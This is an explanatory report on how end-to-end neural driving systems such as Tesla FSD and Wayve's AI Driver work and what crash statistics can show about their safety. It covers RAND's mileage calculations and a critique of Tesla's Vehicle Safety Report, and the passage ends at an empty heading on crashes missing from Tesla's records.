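# Statistical safety arguments for end-to-end neural driving systems

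## How end-to-end driving systems work and why their safety is argued from statistics

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network, or a set of networks trained together, that maps sensor data to a driving path or to steering and pedal commands, with no hand-written driving rules in between. Tesla's driver-assistance product, FSD (Supervised), has worked this way on city streets since version 12. That version began reaching customers in January 2024 (CleanTechnica, *Tesla FSD Version 12*, 2024). Wayve, a London company founded in 2017, sells a similar system, the AI Driver, to carmakers.

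Both companies have to persuade regulators and customers that the result is safe. They argue largely from how the cars have driven, citing miles, collisions, near-misses and interventions by the human driver, because the software contains hardly any driving rules to inspect. What these figures can show depends on how the networks work, who is in charge of the car while the miles accumulate, and some elementary statistics of rare events.

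### From camera images to a steering angle

Older self-driving software is a chain of modules. A perception module finds the vehicles, lanes and pedestrians, a prediction module estimates where they will go, and a planning module picks a path. Engineers specify what each module passes to the next, for example a list of vehicles with their positions, speeds and turn signals. In a Sequoia Capital interview, *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says his company set out to replace this approach. He acknowledges that its users now have deep learning inside most of the modules, but says they still build many of the interfaces and the detailed maps by hand.

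Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, described the end-to-end alternative in a talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). A single network takes in video from eight cameras, navigation instructions, the car's speed and steering, and audio. It needs perhaps 30 seconds of history, since at a stop sign it matters who arrived first. It outputs two numbers, roughly the next steering angle and the next acceleration or braking. Elluswamy puts the input at about two billion tokens, which are small pieces of data such as patches of an image. Most of these come from video, according to the slide notes for an earlier talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*. Seven cameras record 5-megapixel images at 36 frames a second, and 30 seconds of this video, cut into patches of 5 by 5 pixels, makes about 1.5 billion patches.

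He argues for a single network because driving rules can conflict. A car should stay out of the oncoming lane and avoid deep puddles, but it may not be able to do both when a puddle is in its own lane. Whether it should cross the line depends on whether a car is coming and whether the road ahead is visible enough to tell. A module that outputs "puddle" and "lane boundary" has already discarded some of the information needed for that decision.

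Training starts from recorded human driving. The network receives the sensor data from a stretch of road and outputs a path, and the training program measures how far that path departs from the one the human drove. The program then works backwards through the network, adjusting every weight (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) in the direction that shrinks the error. "The gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs," Elluswamy wrote in a post that Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reported. Training, not an engineer, determines what the early layers extract from the pixels. They learn to extract whatever helps reproduce the driving, which can include coincidences. Elluswamy names these spurious correlations as a central difficulty. The network should brake because the car ahead is signalling, not because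 of something that often accompanied braking in the recordings.

Copying also teaches a system little about recovering from dangerous situations, because good drivers seldom get into them. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which a score rewards good outcomes and training strengthens the behaviour that earned it. Tesla's notes for version 14.3, reproduced in TeslaMagz's *V14.3 (2026.2.9.6) Software Update*, mention extra rewards for "proactive safety" around small animals and training on hard traffic-light cases from the customer fleet. Elluswamy says the fleet could supply 500 years of driving a day, but nearly all of it is dull, so Tesla collects only the clips that its filters mark as interesting.

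Tesla's release notes for FSD version 12, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, describe one neural network "replacing over 300k lines of explicit C++ code" for city streets. But highway driving stayed on hand-written logic until the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

Tesla still uses some explicit logic around its network. Automatic emergency braking is still active, since Tesla counts how often it fires while FSD is driving. A driver-monitoring system gives a fixed sequence of warnings and slows the car to a stop if nobody responds. Version 15, which Tesla began releasing in November 2026, has small features that look like programmed rules, such as not reversing when a bike rack is fitted.

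Wayve takes the same basic approach with a wider range of hardware. Kendall says it trains on data from many countries and vehicles, some with cameras only and others with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). He is sceptical of customers who ask for end-to-end AI "with hard constraints", and thinks that hybrids of rules and learning often combine the drawbacks of both. Yet he also wants an architecture that is "functionally safe", and Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* found no details of that component. A 2024 Wayve post describes an "Emergency Reflex" that the company trains with simulated data, so at least that part appears to be learned. It is unclear whether Wayve also uses hand-written checks on the planned path.

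### Why inspection gives way to observed performance

A safety engineer working on conventional software writes a requirement, such as "the car shall stop fully at a stop sign". The engineer traces it to the function that implements it, has a colleague review that function, and tests it first alone and then with the code around it. If a car rolls through a stop sign, somebody can look for the faulty step and check what else the repair affects.

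InsideEVs' *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* describes a demonstration of version 12 in which the car slowed at a stop sign but did not halt completely. The software had no stop-sign function that engineers could correct. Musk boasted during the drive that no line of code tells the car what a roundabout is. Developers fix such a fault by retraining the system on better examples, which changes weights that other manoeuvres also use. They can find out whether the stops improved, and whether anything else got worse, only through more driving, real or simulated.

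Tesla makes a version of this argument to regulators in its *Article 39* dossier, which it compiled to win an exemption from the international rules for driver assistance. There, Tesla calls its method of choosing a path "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". Kendall goes further and calls it naive to expect to build a complex intelligent machine and still trace each outcome to a single line of code.

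Some end-to-end systems are easier to check than others. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also trains its system end to end, but divides it into three large components. One identifies the objects around the car, and Understanding AI points out that engineers who know what was in a scene can check that component's output directly. They can't do this with a network that outputs only a path.

Developers of single networks reply that they can inspect what the network is doing. Elluswamy says engineers can attach "probes" that make the network output a three-dimensional reconstruction of its surroundings, or a written explanation of what it is about to do. *Wayve unveils AI model Lingo-1 that explains its decision making* (Smyth, 2023) reports that Wayve announced a model in 2023, LINGO-1, that comments on driving decisions in plain language. These tools are useful for debugging. If the reconstruction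 lacks a pedestrian, the engineers have probably found the fault. If it includes the pedestrian, they know that the network had the information, but not that it used the information to steer. Elluswamy also says that Tesla can detach the reasoning outputs when the car is driving, because the car has no time to produce them all, and outputs that are switched off cannot prevent a bad decision on the road.

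Tesla also replays old failures in a learned simulator to see whether a new network handles them. In one of Elluswamy's examples, a driver had intervened because the car passed too close to a pedestrian with a dog, and the new network steers wider. The simulated scene was missing a stop sign that was in the original. He judged that this did not matter for the test, and he may well be right, but someone has to make that judgement for every scene. Replay covers only known failures and the variations engineers think to add, so the evidence for other situations comes from the cars' record on the road.

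### Who is driving: Level 2 and Level 4

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving systems into levels by how they divide the work between human and machine. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road for hazards, intervenes when necessary and remains responsible throughout. Tesla's FSD is a Level 2 system, and the company stresses that the level describes the manufacturer's intended division of roles, not the technology's capability. A car that drives for an hour without a correction is still at Level 2 if its driver has to supervise.

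At Level 4 the system does all the driving within stated limits, such as a certain area or certain weather, and does not rely on a human to take over. If something fails, the system has to bring the car to a safe stop. In practice, this makes the companies that build and run the system responsible for the driving, rather than the person in the seat, though who pays after a crash depends on local law.

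A developer can work at both Level 2 and Level 4 with much the same software. Tesla runs robotaxis in Austin that, according to Elluswamy, have had no one supervising in the car since early 2026. IoT Insider reported that Wayve's first London rides through Uber keep a trained, licensed driver aboard. This difference greatly affects the statistics. A crash at Level 2 usually means that the system erred and the human failed to catch it, or that no one could have prevented it. At Level 4, there is no one in the driver's seat to keep the system's errors from becoming crashes.

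### Counting rare crashes

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the exposure, which is the amount of driving during which they occurred. For example, 12 crashes in 6 million miles is a rate of 2 crashes per million miles.

Such counts vary a good deal by chance. The usual model is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that crashes occur independently and at a constant rate. If the expected number of crashes is μ (the rate multiplied by the miles), the probability of seeing k crashes is e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!. For example, if a car with a true rate of one crash per million miles drives 2 million miles, μ is 2. The probability of no crashes is then e^(−2), or about 14%. The probability of four or more crashes, which would make the observed rate at least double the true rate, is also about 14%.

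Real fleets do not have a constant rate, because roads and drivers vary and the software changes during the count. In an example from Fortune, the highway figures in owners' reports on version 12.5 combined data from builds that still used hand-written logic with data from builds that used the network.

A 95% confidence interval shows the uncertainty due to chance as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate 95% of the time over many repetitions. Ten crashes in 10 million miles give a rate of 1 per million miles, with an interval from about 0.48 to 1.84. A hundred crashes in 100 million miles give the same rate with a narrower interval, from 0.81 to 1.22. The relative precision depends on the number of crashes, so a safer car must be driven more miles to estimate its crash rate equally precisely. This is why RAND, an American research organisation, calculated such large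 mileage totals.

Analysts compare two groups by dividing one group's rate by the other's, which gives the incidence rate ratio (IRR). Suppose cars with a system have 10 crashes in 10 million miles and cars without it have 40 in 20 million. The rates are 1 and 2 per million miles, so the IRR is 0.5. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.25 to 1.0, so even an apparent halving, based on 50 crashes in total, is barely distinguishable from no difference. Tesla estimates its collision ratios with Poisson regression, which fits the same model to several groups at once.

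None of this arithmetic corrects for confounding, a difference between the groups that changes the crash rate and can be mistaken for an effect of the system. In North America in 2025, 63% of the FSD miles in Tesla's dossier were on highways, compared with 46% of the miles people drove manually in Teslas with active safety features such as emergency braking. If FSD had no effect, and every car crashed 0.5 times per million highway miles and 2 times per million miles elsewhere, the FSD group would still have about 1.05 crashes per million miles and the manual group 1.31, an IRR of 0.80. The apparent 20% improvement would come entirely from the difference in roads, and a billion more miles with the same mix would only make it look more certain.

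For this reason, Tesla compares rates within four classes of road. It concedes that within each class it does not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, all of which could affect when a driver switches FSD on.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who argue about these systems often conflate three claims: that a car with the system and a supervising driver is safer than a car without the system, that the system alone is safer than a human driver, and that the next release will be as safe as the last.

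If confounding is controlled for, collision counts from cars with FSD engaged could show that a driver and the system together crash less often than a driver without it, but they provide little evidence about how safe the system is alone. For example, if the unsupervised network would cause a crash every 100,000 miles and supervising drivers prevent 98 of every 100 of those crashes, the fleet would record one crash every 5 million miles. Without the drivers, the same software would crash fifty times as often.

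In its application dossier, Tesla credits the low collision rates partly to the driver's ability to take over and to the monitoring that keeps drivers attentive, and objects to any assessment of FSD on its manoeuvres alone. That is a fair description of a Level 2 product. But in its launch video for version 15, Tesla calls FSD "9x safer than a human", as the motoring site paultan.org reported in *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). Tesla's safety report gives the same ratio for cars using FSD under human supervision, compared with the average US driver. To show that the system alone is safer than a human, Tesla would need data from miles driven with no human there to correct its errors, or a sound way to work out what would have happened without those corrections.

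A collision record covers only the networks that produced it, so the claim about the next release needs another kind of evidence. Tesla announced that version 15 upgrades "every part of the end-to-end driving network", and its latest collision figures came out in October 2026, a month before the first customers received that version. Tesla says the new release improves the rate of critical interventions 25-fold, but it does not define a critical intervention or name the baseline. Phil Duan, one of its self-driving leads, wrote that the gain only becomes visible over millions of miles. Tesla may already have some of those miles, since techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View* reports that it had been testing the software in its robotaxis for months. Outsiders had no comparable record for customers' cars, so they could apply the older collision figures to version 15 only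 by assuming that the new network is at least as safe as the ones it replaced.

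## RAND's calculation of how many miles would show that a car is safe

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive before their record could show that they were safe. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 autonomous cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009 and had been in 11 crashes, none fatal. Blanco and colleagues compared that record with human driving but could not draw any conclusions from it about injuries or deaths.

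Kalra and Paddock used the rates for human drivers in the United States as benchmarks: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

### A record without deaths

The simplest case is a fleet that has driven n miles without a death. Suppose its true death rate is F per mile. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − F, and if the miles are independent, the chance of getting through all n is (1 − F)^n. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

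(1 − F)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − F) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so F is about 3/n, and n is about 3/F. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, n comes to 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock imagined a test fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving at 25 miles an hour day and night, all year. The fleet would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so it would take 12.5 years to finish.

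The 3 in the rule comes from choosing 95% confidence. At 99% confidence it becomes 4.6, and the required distance rises to about 420 million miles. At 50%, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, it is 0.69, and 64 million miles would be enough.

Here, 95% confidence means that if the rate were above the limit, the car would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record over that distance, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). It does not mean that the car has a 95% chance of being at least as safe as a human driver. To get a probability that the car is safe, an assessor also has to say how safe it seemed before the test, which is the idea behind conservative Bayesian inference.

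The test is also hard for safe cars to pass. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would have only a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. The chance would be 22% at half the human death rate and 74% at a tenth of it. So 275 million miles is a minimum, and the developer of a reasonably safe car should expect to need more.

In July 2026 Tesla's AI chief said the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, 2026). The rule of three puts the upper limit on their rate at one notable incident every 127,000 miles. Human drivers have a reported crash about every 526,000 miles. If a notable incident is something like a reported crash, the record does not rule out that the robotaxis crash four times as often as people do. Average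 human drivers would have about an even chance of driving that far without a reported crash.

### Measuring a rate and proving an improvement

Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to estimate the death rate of a fleet that does have fatal crashes. Under the Poisson model, a count of x deaths has a standard deviation of about √x, so the 95% interval extends 1.96√x on either side, or 1.96/√x as a fraction of the count. Reducing that fraction to 20% requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which the 100-car fleet would need 400 years to drive. Halving the error to 10% would require four times as many deaths and about 35 billion miles.

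Proving that a car is better than a human takes more still. Suppose the car's true death rate is 20% below the human one, at 0.872 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock want at most a 5% chance of passing a car that is no better than a human, and an 80% chance of passing this one, which really is better. (Statisticians call the 80% the power of the test.) The miles needed are

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

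where λ is the car's death rate and H is the human one. The two numbers on top are the standard deviations that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The answer is 11.3 billion miles, or 518 years.

Over that distance, the expected number of deaths is 124 at the human rate and 99 at the car's rate. Chance alone moves a count of 99 by about 10 in either direction, so a gap of 25 is just wide enough to detect reliably. Dropping the 80% requirement cuts the distance needed to 5 billion miles, but then a car that is truly 20% better fails the test half the time.

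Later in 2016 the work appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to safety* (2016), the journal version, has the same totals as the RAND report:

| Goal | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show with 95% confidence, from a record with no events, that the rate is no higher than the human one | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
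| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Show a 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The totals for injuries and crashes are smaller because they are about 70 and 174 times as common as deaths, respectively. Kalra and Paddock thought it looked possible to assess only crash rates this way, and that even this might take years.

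The required mileage depends heavily on the size of the improvement. Showing that a car's death rate is 5% lower than a human's would take 215 billion miles. For a car with a ninth of the human death rate, the formula gives about 80 million miles, which can't be right because even a record without deaths needs 275 million. The formula relies on an approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend only when the expected number of deaths is above 30, and here it is about 0.1. An exact Poisson calculation gives roughly 435 million miles, about 4% of the 11 billion needed for a car that is 20% better than a human.

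Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that the totals are too low in other respects. They treat the human death rate as a known constant, but it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved. The human crash rate is also uncertain. The reported rate is 190 per 100 million miles, but the true rate may be 382 because many crashes go unreported. A car that logs every collision will therefore look worse than it should when compared with the reported rate.

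### Testing for very low failure rates

The problem is older than self-driving cars. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued that testing alone cannot show that software fails extremely rarely. Summarising this result, Zhao and colleagues, who include Strigini, write that some systems must be so reliable that showing this reliability through failure-free operation alone would take an infeasible amount of testing.

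Civil aviation aims for about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Under the rule of three, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft, or 340 years for a fleet of a thousand.

Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this. One was to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as engineers fix bugs, but they found that this still needed too much testing. Another was to run several separately written programs side by side, so that the others could compensate for an error in one. This helps greatly if the programs fail independently, but no feasible experiment can establish that they do at such low failure rates.

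Driving is a less extreme case than aviation. At 25 miles an hour, the US death rate is about one death per 3.7 million hours, some 270 times the aviation target, and a large enough fleet can test for that. But Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers are likely to aim for a much lower rate than that of human drivers, something like one fatal event per 10 billion miles. Showing that would take 30 billion miles without a fatal event.

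### What the calculation assumes

All of these totals rest on the assumptions that the failure rate is constant, the miles are independent, the system stays the same, and the test driving resembles future driving. Zhao and colleagues consider the first two reasonable approximations in many, but not all, practical cases.

The formulas can assume a constant crash rate even though rates differ between roads, because the sum of independent Poisson counts with different rates still follows a Poisson distribution. They work for the average rate as long as the mix of roads and weather stays the same. They become unreliable when the mix changes, for example because a developer enters a new country or customers begin to trust the system on harder roads. Zhao and colleagues treat a move to another country as a change that calls for a separate failure rate.

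Crashes are less likely to be independent with a learned system than with human drivers, because every car on a given release runs the same network. If that network misreads a new type of road sign, many cars may make the same error in the same week. Crashes would then come in clusters, and their count would vary more than under a Poisson model. If crashes always came in groups of four, estimating the crash rate to a given precision would take four times as many miles.

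The calculation's most clearly false assumption is that the system stays the same throughout the test. In the journal version, Kalra and Paddock add that developers will probably improve their cars during a test lasting several years, and that these changes to the technology may increase the miles required. Suppose a fleet drives 250 million miles on one release and 25 million on the next, all without a death. The combined record reaches 275 million miles, but the miles on the new release alone rule out only death rates above 12 per 100 million miles, which is 11 times the US rate.

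Zhao and colleagues offer a possible defence of pooling miles from different releases. If a simple, separately verified safety system catches most of the network's errors, the overall failure rate might stay roughly constant while the network changes. They regard this as only a first approximation, because retraining changes which errors the safety system has to catch. The defence is even weaker for an end-to-end system with little hand-written checking around it.

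### What today's fleets can show

Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 cars. Tesla says FSD has more than 1.7 million active subscriptions, according to Texas Public Radio's *Seniors embrace Tesla automated driving technology despite questions about safety* (2026). In late November 2026, the company's public counter reached 18 billion supervised miles, about 40% of them in cities, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*. The latest billion took a little over three weeks, or roughly 40 million miles a day. At the start of the year, the fleet was driving 14 million miles a day, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026).

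At the current pace, Tesla's customers drive about as far in 13 hours as the RAND fleet would in a year. They drive 275 million miles in a week and 11 billion in about nine months. Kalra and Paddock called such totals impossible to reach before cars went on sale, and for a test fleet they were right. Tesla reached them by first selling the system for use under human supervision, so that customers drove the miles.

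Chance is now a minor source of error for a fleet of this size. Tesla's October 2026 safety report, as cited by the French site Tesla Mag in *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*, lists 1,579 major collisions in 9.48 billion North American miles over twelve months. By the 1.96/√x formula, the margin of error on that rate is about 5%. At the human death rate, the same distance would bring about 103 deaths, so an estimate of the fleet's death rate could also meet RAND's 20% standard.

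Another 10 billion miles would narrow the interval slightly but would not remove confounding or the effect of the supervising driver, or make the figures easier to check. Bryan Reimer, who studies drivers and technology at MIT, told Texas Public Radio that Tesla releases too little data for anyone to verify its safety claims independently.

Elon Musk's threshold of 10 billion miles, which Electrek reports he raised from 6 billion, was an estimate of how much driving data Tesla needed to achieve safe unsupervised driving. Although the figure is close to RAND's 11 billion, reaching it would not show whether the resulting system passes a statistical test.

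Driverless fleets have driven far fewer miles. Tesla's unsupervised robotaxis reached a total of one million miles in early September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). Amar Ujala reports an estimated 6 million miles without a safety monitor in the car by 24 November. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving. Even if all 10 million were driverless and free of deaths, the upper limit on the death rate would be 30 per 100 million miles, about 28 times the US rate. The same distance provides more information about ordinary crashes, since human drivers would have about 19 reported crashes over it, but showing a 20% improvement would take 65 million miles.

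Teslarati reports that Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles with no human driver. That is more than the 161 million miles RAND calculated are needed to show a 20% improvement in injuries, but less than the 275 million needed to assess deaths, even if none occur. Comparisons of injury and airbag deployment rates are therefore realistic for Waymo, but a comparison of death rates is still weak.

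A single release of FSD has also driven far fewer miles than the counter's total of 18 billion, which combines many years of software. Amar Ujala points out that the total does not show how far cars have driven on version 15. If the entire fleet ran one release for six weeks, it would cover about 1.7 billion miles. At the human death rate, there would be about 18 deaths over that distance, enough to estimate the death rate to within about 46%. If major collisions happened at roughly the current rate, their rate could be estimated to within about 12%.

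By then the release would already be on every car. If Tesla instead sent it first to 1% of the fleet, those cars would drive 400,000 miles a day and need almost two years to reach 275 million. In their first week they would cover 2.8 million miles, and even if the new release had doubled the rate of major collisions, there would be a 39% chance of seeing none. Near-misses are more frequent, so they might give an earlier warning if they predict crashes.

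## Tesla's Vehicle Safety Report

The "9x safer" figure comes from Tesla's Vehicle Safety Report, a web page the company updates every quarter. The report took its current form in November 2025. Before that, Tesla released little more than one comparison a quarter, mostly about Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system for highways.

Autopilot's best quarter was the first of 2024, according to InsideEVs, with 7.63 million miles between crashes when it was on and 955,000 when it was off. For the third quarter of 2024, InsideEVs' *Tesla Just Released Autopilot Crash Data. We Have Doubts* gives 7.08 million miles, against 670,000 for the average US driver. A year later, the Autopilot figure had fallen to 6.36 million, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. Comparisons of this sort were behind Tesla executives' repeated claim through 2025 that FSD was ten times safer than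 a human. Nobody outside Tesla could tell how much of the gap between Autopilot and human driving was due to Autopilot and how much to highways, where crashes are rarer.

### How Tesla counts collisions

When a Tesla crashes, the car automatically sends the company a record, so the count does not depend on a driver or police officer filing a report. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* explains that Tesla takes its definitions from a federal regulation. A major collision deploys an airbag or another single-use pyrotechnic restraint, such as most seat-belt pretensioners, which use a small charge to tighten the belt. A minor collision deploys none of these but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Tesla counts collisions regardless of fault and excludes China.

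Tesla counts a crash as an FSD crash if FSD was active at any point in the five seconds before impact, even if the driver had already taken over. Without this rule, crashes in which FSD disengaged just before impact would be left out of the FSD count.

Tesla compares the result with figures for Teslas driven manually with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, for Teslas built before 2014, which lack those features, and with a "US average". Tesla estimates this average by dividing all the miles driven in the country by the number of vehicles in crashes where a tow truck removed at least one passenger vehicle. The vehicle count comes from the Crash Investigation Sampling System, a federal survey of police-reported crashes. In the February 2026 edition, it was nearly 5 million vehicles over about 3.3 trillion miles.

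The federal data have no category that matches Tesla's minor collisions, and do not split highways from other roads the way Tesla does. Tesla fills both gaps with ratios from its own manually driven cars. Those cars have about three minor collisions for every major one, so Tesla assumes the same ratio for the whole country. Any error in the major-collision baseline therefore also affects Tesla's off-highway claim and its claim of seven times fewer minor collisions than the US average.

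The November 2025 figures below come from Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025), and the February figures from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). The July row is from the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), and the October row is from Tesla Mag.

| Edition | Major collisions on FSD | FSD miles | Miles per major collision: FSD | Tesla driven manually, active safety | US average |
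|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 715 | 3.65 billion | 5.11 million | – | 699,000 |
| February 2026 | 830 | 4.4 billion | 5.3 million | 2.2 million | 660,000 |
| July 2026 | – | – | 5.5 million | 2.2 million | – |
| October 2026 | 1,579 | 9.48 billion | 6.01 million | 2.03 million | 660,000 |

Between the first and last editions, the ratio of FSD's distance between major collisions to the US average rose from 7.3 to 9.1. Most of the increase came from FSD's distance, which grew by 18%. The rest came from Tesla's estimate of the US average, which fell by 6%.

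### The average American car

The ninefold ratio is the product of two smaller ones. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features go 3.1 times as far between major collisions as the average US vehicle. Teslas on FSD go 3.0 times as far as the manually driven Teslas, and only this second ratio could be an effect of FSD.

Vehicle age may explain much of the first difference. A Reuters investigation of 28 May, reprinted in full by Carrier Management (2026), gives the average age of a Tesla as 4.1 years and that of all US vehicles as 12.8. New cars from almost every manufacturer now have emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the same objection in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025). He thinks a buyer should compare a Tesla with FSD to a similar new car that has a system like General Motors' Super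 Cruise.

The other large problem is that Tesla counts different crashes for its own cars than for everyone else's. It counts its own crashes when a restraint deploys, but its figure for other cars comes from a federal total of crashes in which at least one vehicle was towed. Many of those crashes are too mild to set off an airbag, and the total includes every vehicle involved, even those that were driven away. Marco Benedetti, a former statistician at the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, redid the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes for both groups. He found that Teslas using driver assistance went about three times as far between crashes as the average vehicle, rather than ten times. Two other researchers checked his work. The same correction would reduce the ratio in the October 2026 edition from nine to about three.

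That may be too large a correction. Tesla's pre-2014 cars are about as old as the average US car and lack the newer safety features, yet they go 846,000 miles between major collisions, 28% further than the US average that Tesla reports. If the baseline were three times too broad, these old Teslas would be having comparable crashes more than twice as often as other cars of their age, which is possible but would be surprising. More likely, Tesla's category is also broader than airbag crashes, because a pretensioner can fire when no airbag does. In that case the right correction is a factor between one and three, and Tesla could settle the question by publishing a separate count of airbag deployments.

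Tesla defends its choice of data by saying that the survey of tow-away crashes comes closest to its own category, since 71.7% of the crashes in the broader federal sample of police reports caused only property damage. It also mentions an error that could work against it. NHTSA estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so the baseline may miss some human crashes. The unreported share is probably much lower when a car needs towing. Tesla's main answer is that the US average only reinforces the comparison between its own cars, which it calls "the most direct and statistically valid". It did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

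Tesla's advertising relies on the other comparison. On its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page, Tesla tells customers that the system "keeps you safer with 7x fewer major and minor collisions". According to the Reuters article in Carrier Management, Tesla also says FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year. Researchers told Reuters that this figure assumes FSD Teslas would replace every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and that each would be at least seven times safer than the one it replaced.

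### Driving with FSD on and off

The comparison between Teslas avoids most of these problems, because the cars are of similar age and record crashes in the same way. It could still favour FSD because of differences in who uses it, where, and when.

Road type is the easiest difference to account for. People use FSD more on highways, so Tesla also publishes separate figures for highways and other roads. Using the highway figures for November 2025, Koopman gets 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD and 5 million without it, a ratio of 1.8. In the next edition of the report, the ratio for all roads was about 2.4.

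Koopman also doubts Tesla's definition of a highway. Tesla refers to map data, lane counts and controlled access, but doesn't specify exactly which roads qualify. "Highway" can mean a motorway or a fast rural road with junctions, and Koopman cites Pennsylvania data in which state highways without controlled access had 6.5 times the death rate of the state's turnpike. He also argues, less convincingly, that Tesla's baseline differs from federal data by a factor of 5.7. He gets that number by combining Tesla's ratio of collisions off and on highways with NHTSA's ratio of deaths on rural and urban roads. Rural crashes happen at higher speeds and are more often fatal, so the two ratios should differ even if Tesla has classified every road correctly.

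In *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data*, civil engineer Noah Goodall estimated how much such differences mattered in the old Autopilot reports. He adjusted the crash rates to a common mix of roads, then adjusted for drivers' ages. Autopilot's apparent advantage over manually driven Teslas shrank sharply after the first adjustment and disappeared after the second. Goodall had to take the road mix and drivers' ages from outside sources because Tesla did not publish them. His result doesn't carry over directly to FSD, which people also use in cities, but it shows that such adjustments can eliminate an apparent advantage.

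Separating highways from other roads does not correct for drivers choosing when to use FSD. Koopman mentions reports that the system turns off in sun glare, which also makes it harder for humans to see. Suppose a tenth of all driving is ten times as dangerous as the rest, and owners never use FSD for that tenth. Even if FSD had no effect, people who drive everything manually would then crash 1.9 times as often per mile as the FSD group, which is about the size of the highway gap. Nobody outside Tesla knows whether owners are nearly this selective. Tesla's dossier for European regulators reports 40–69% fewer major collisions than in manual driving within each class of road, but drivers' choices could also affect that comparison.

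The table shows a possible sign of such selection. Between February and October 2026, manually driven Teslas went from 2.2 million miles per major collision to 2.03 million. The February figure alone is based on over 16,000 crashes, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Owners may now leave more of the easy driving to FSD and do the harder driving themselves. If so, some of FSD's growing lead comes from a change in manual driving.

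Owners who use FSD may also differ from those who don't. In November 2025, the total of 6.4 billion FSD miles averaged only about 2,200 miles for each of the roughly 2.9 million US cars equipped for it. Koopman infers that many owners do not use FSD, and suggests that those who do may be older, richer and in areas with better roads. Comparing the same owners with FSD on and off would remove much of this difference.

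Zurich Australia gives FSD users cheaper premiums, and techAU's *Driving with FSD enabled is definitively safer after 160 million km* (2026) takes this as confirmation that the software prevents claims. The discount doesn't establish this, because an insurer can profitably offer one to any group that makes fewer claims, including a group of careful drivers.

The same article includes Tesla's figures for Australia and New Zealand, where cars on FSD had 40% fewer collisions of both kinds than manually driven Teslas. The October figures for North America show a reduction of about 61%. The Australasian result is based on only about 90 FSD collisions, so the range for that reduction is roughly 26% to 51%. The North American figure is outside this range, so the difference between the regions is probably real. Either the system performs differently on those roads or people use it differently.

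Tesla's data count against a large increase in the crash rate of cars using FSD with a supervising driver. If supervised FSD had twice the major-collision rate of manual driving in comparable conditions, differences in roads, timing and owners would together have to favor FSD by a factor of about six to produce the October figures, which seems unlikely. Koopman concludes that the report provides no useful information about FSD's practical safety. He also says that a fair comparison might even find FSD more dangerous, which is right for a modest increase in danger.

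### Crashes that Tesla's records miss

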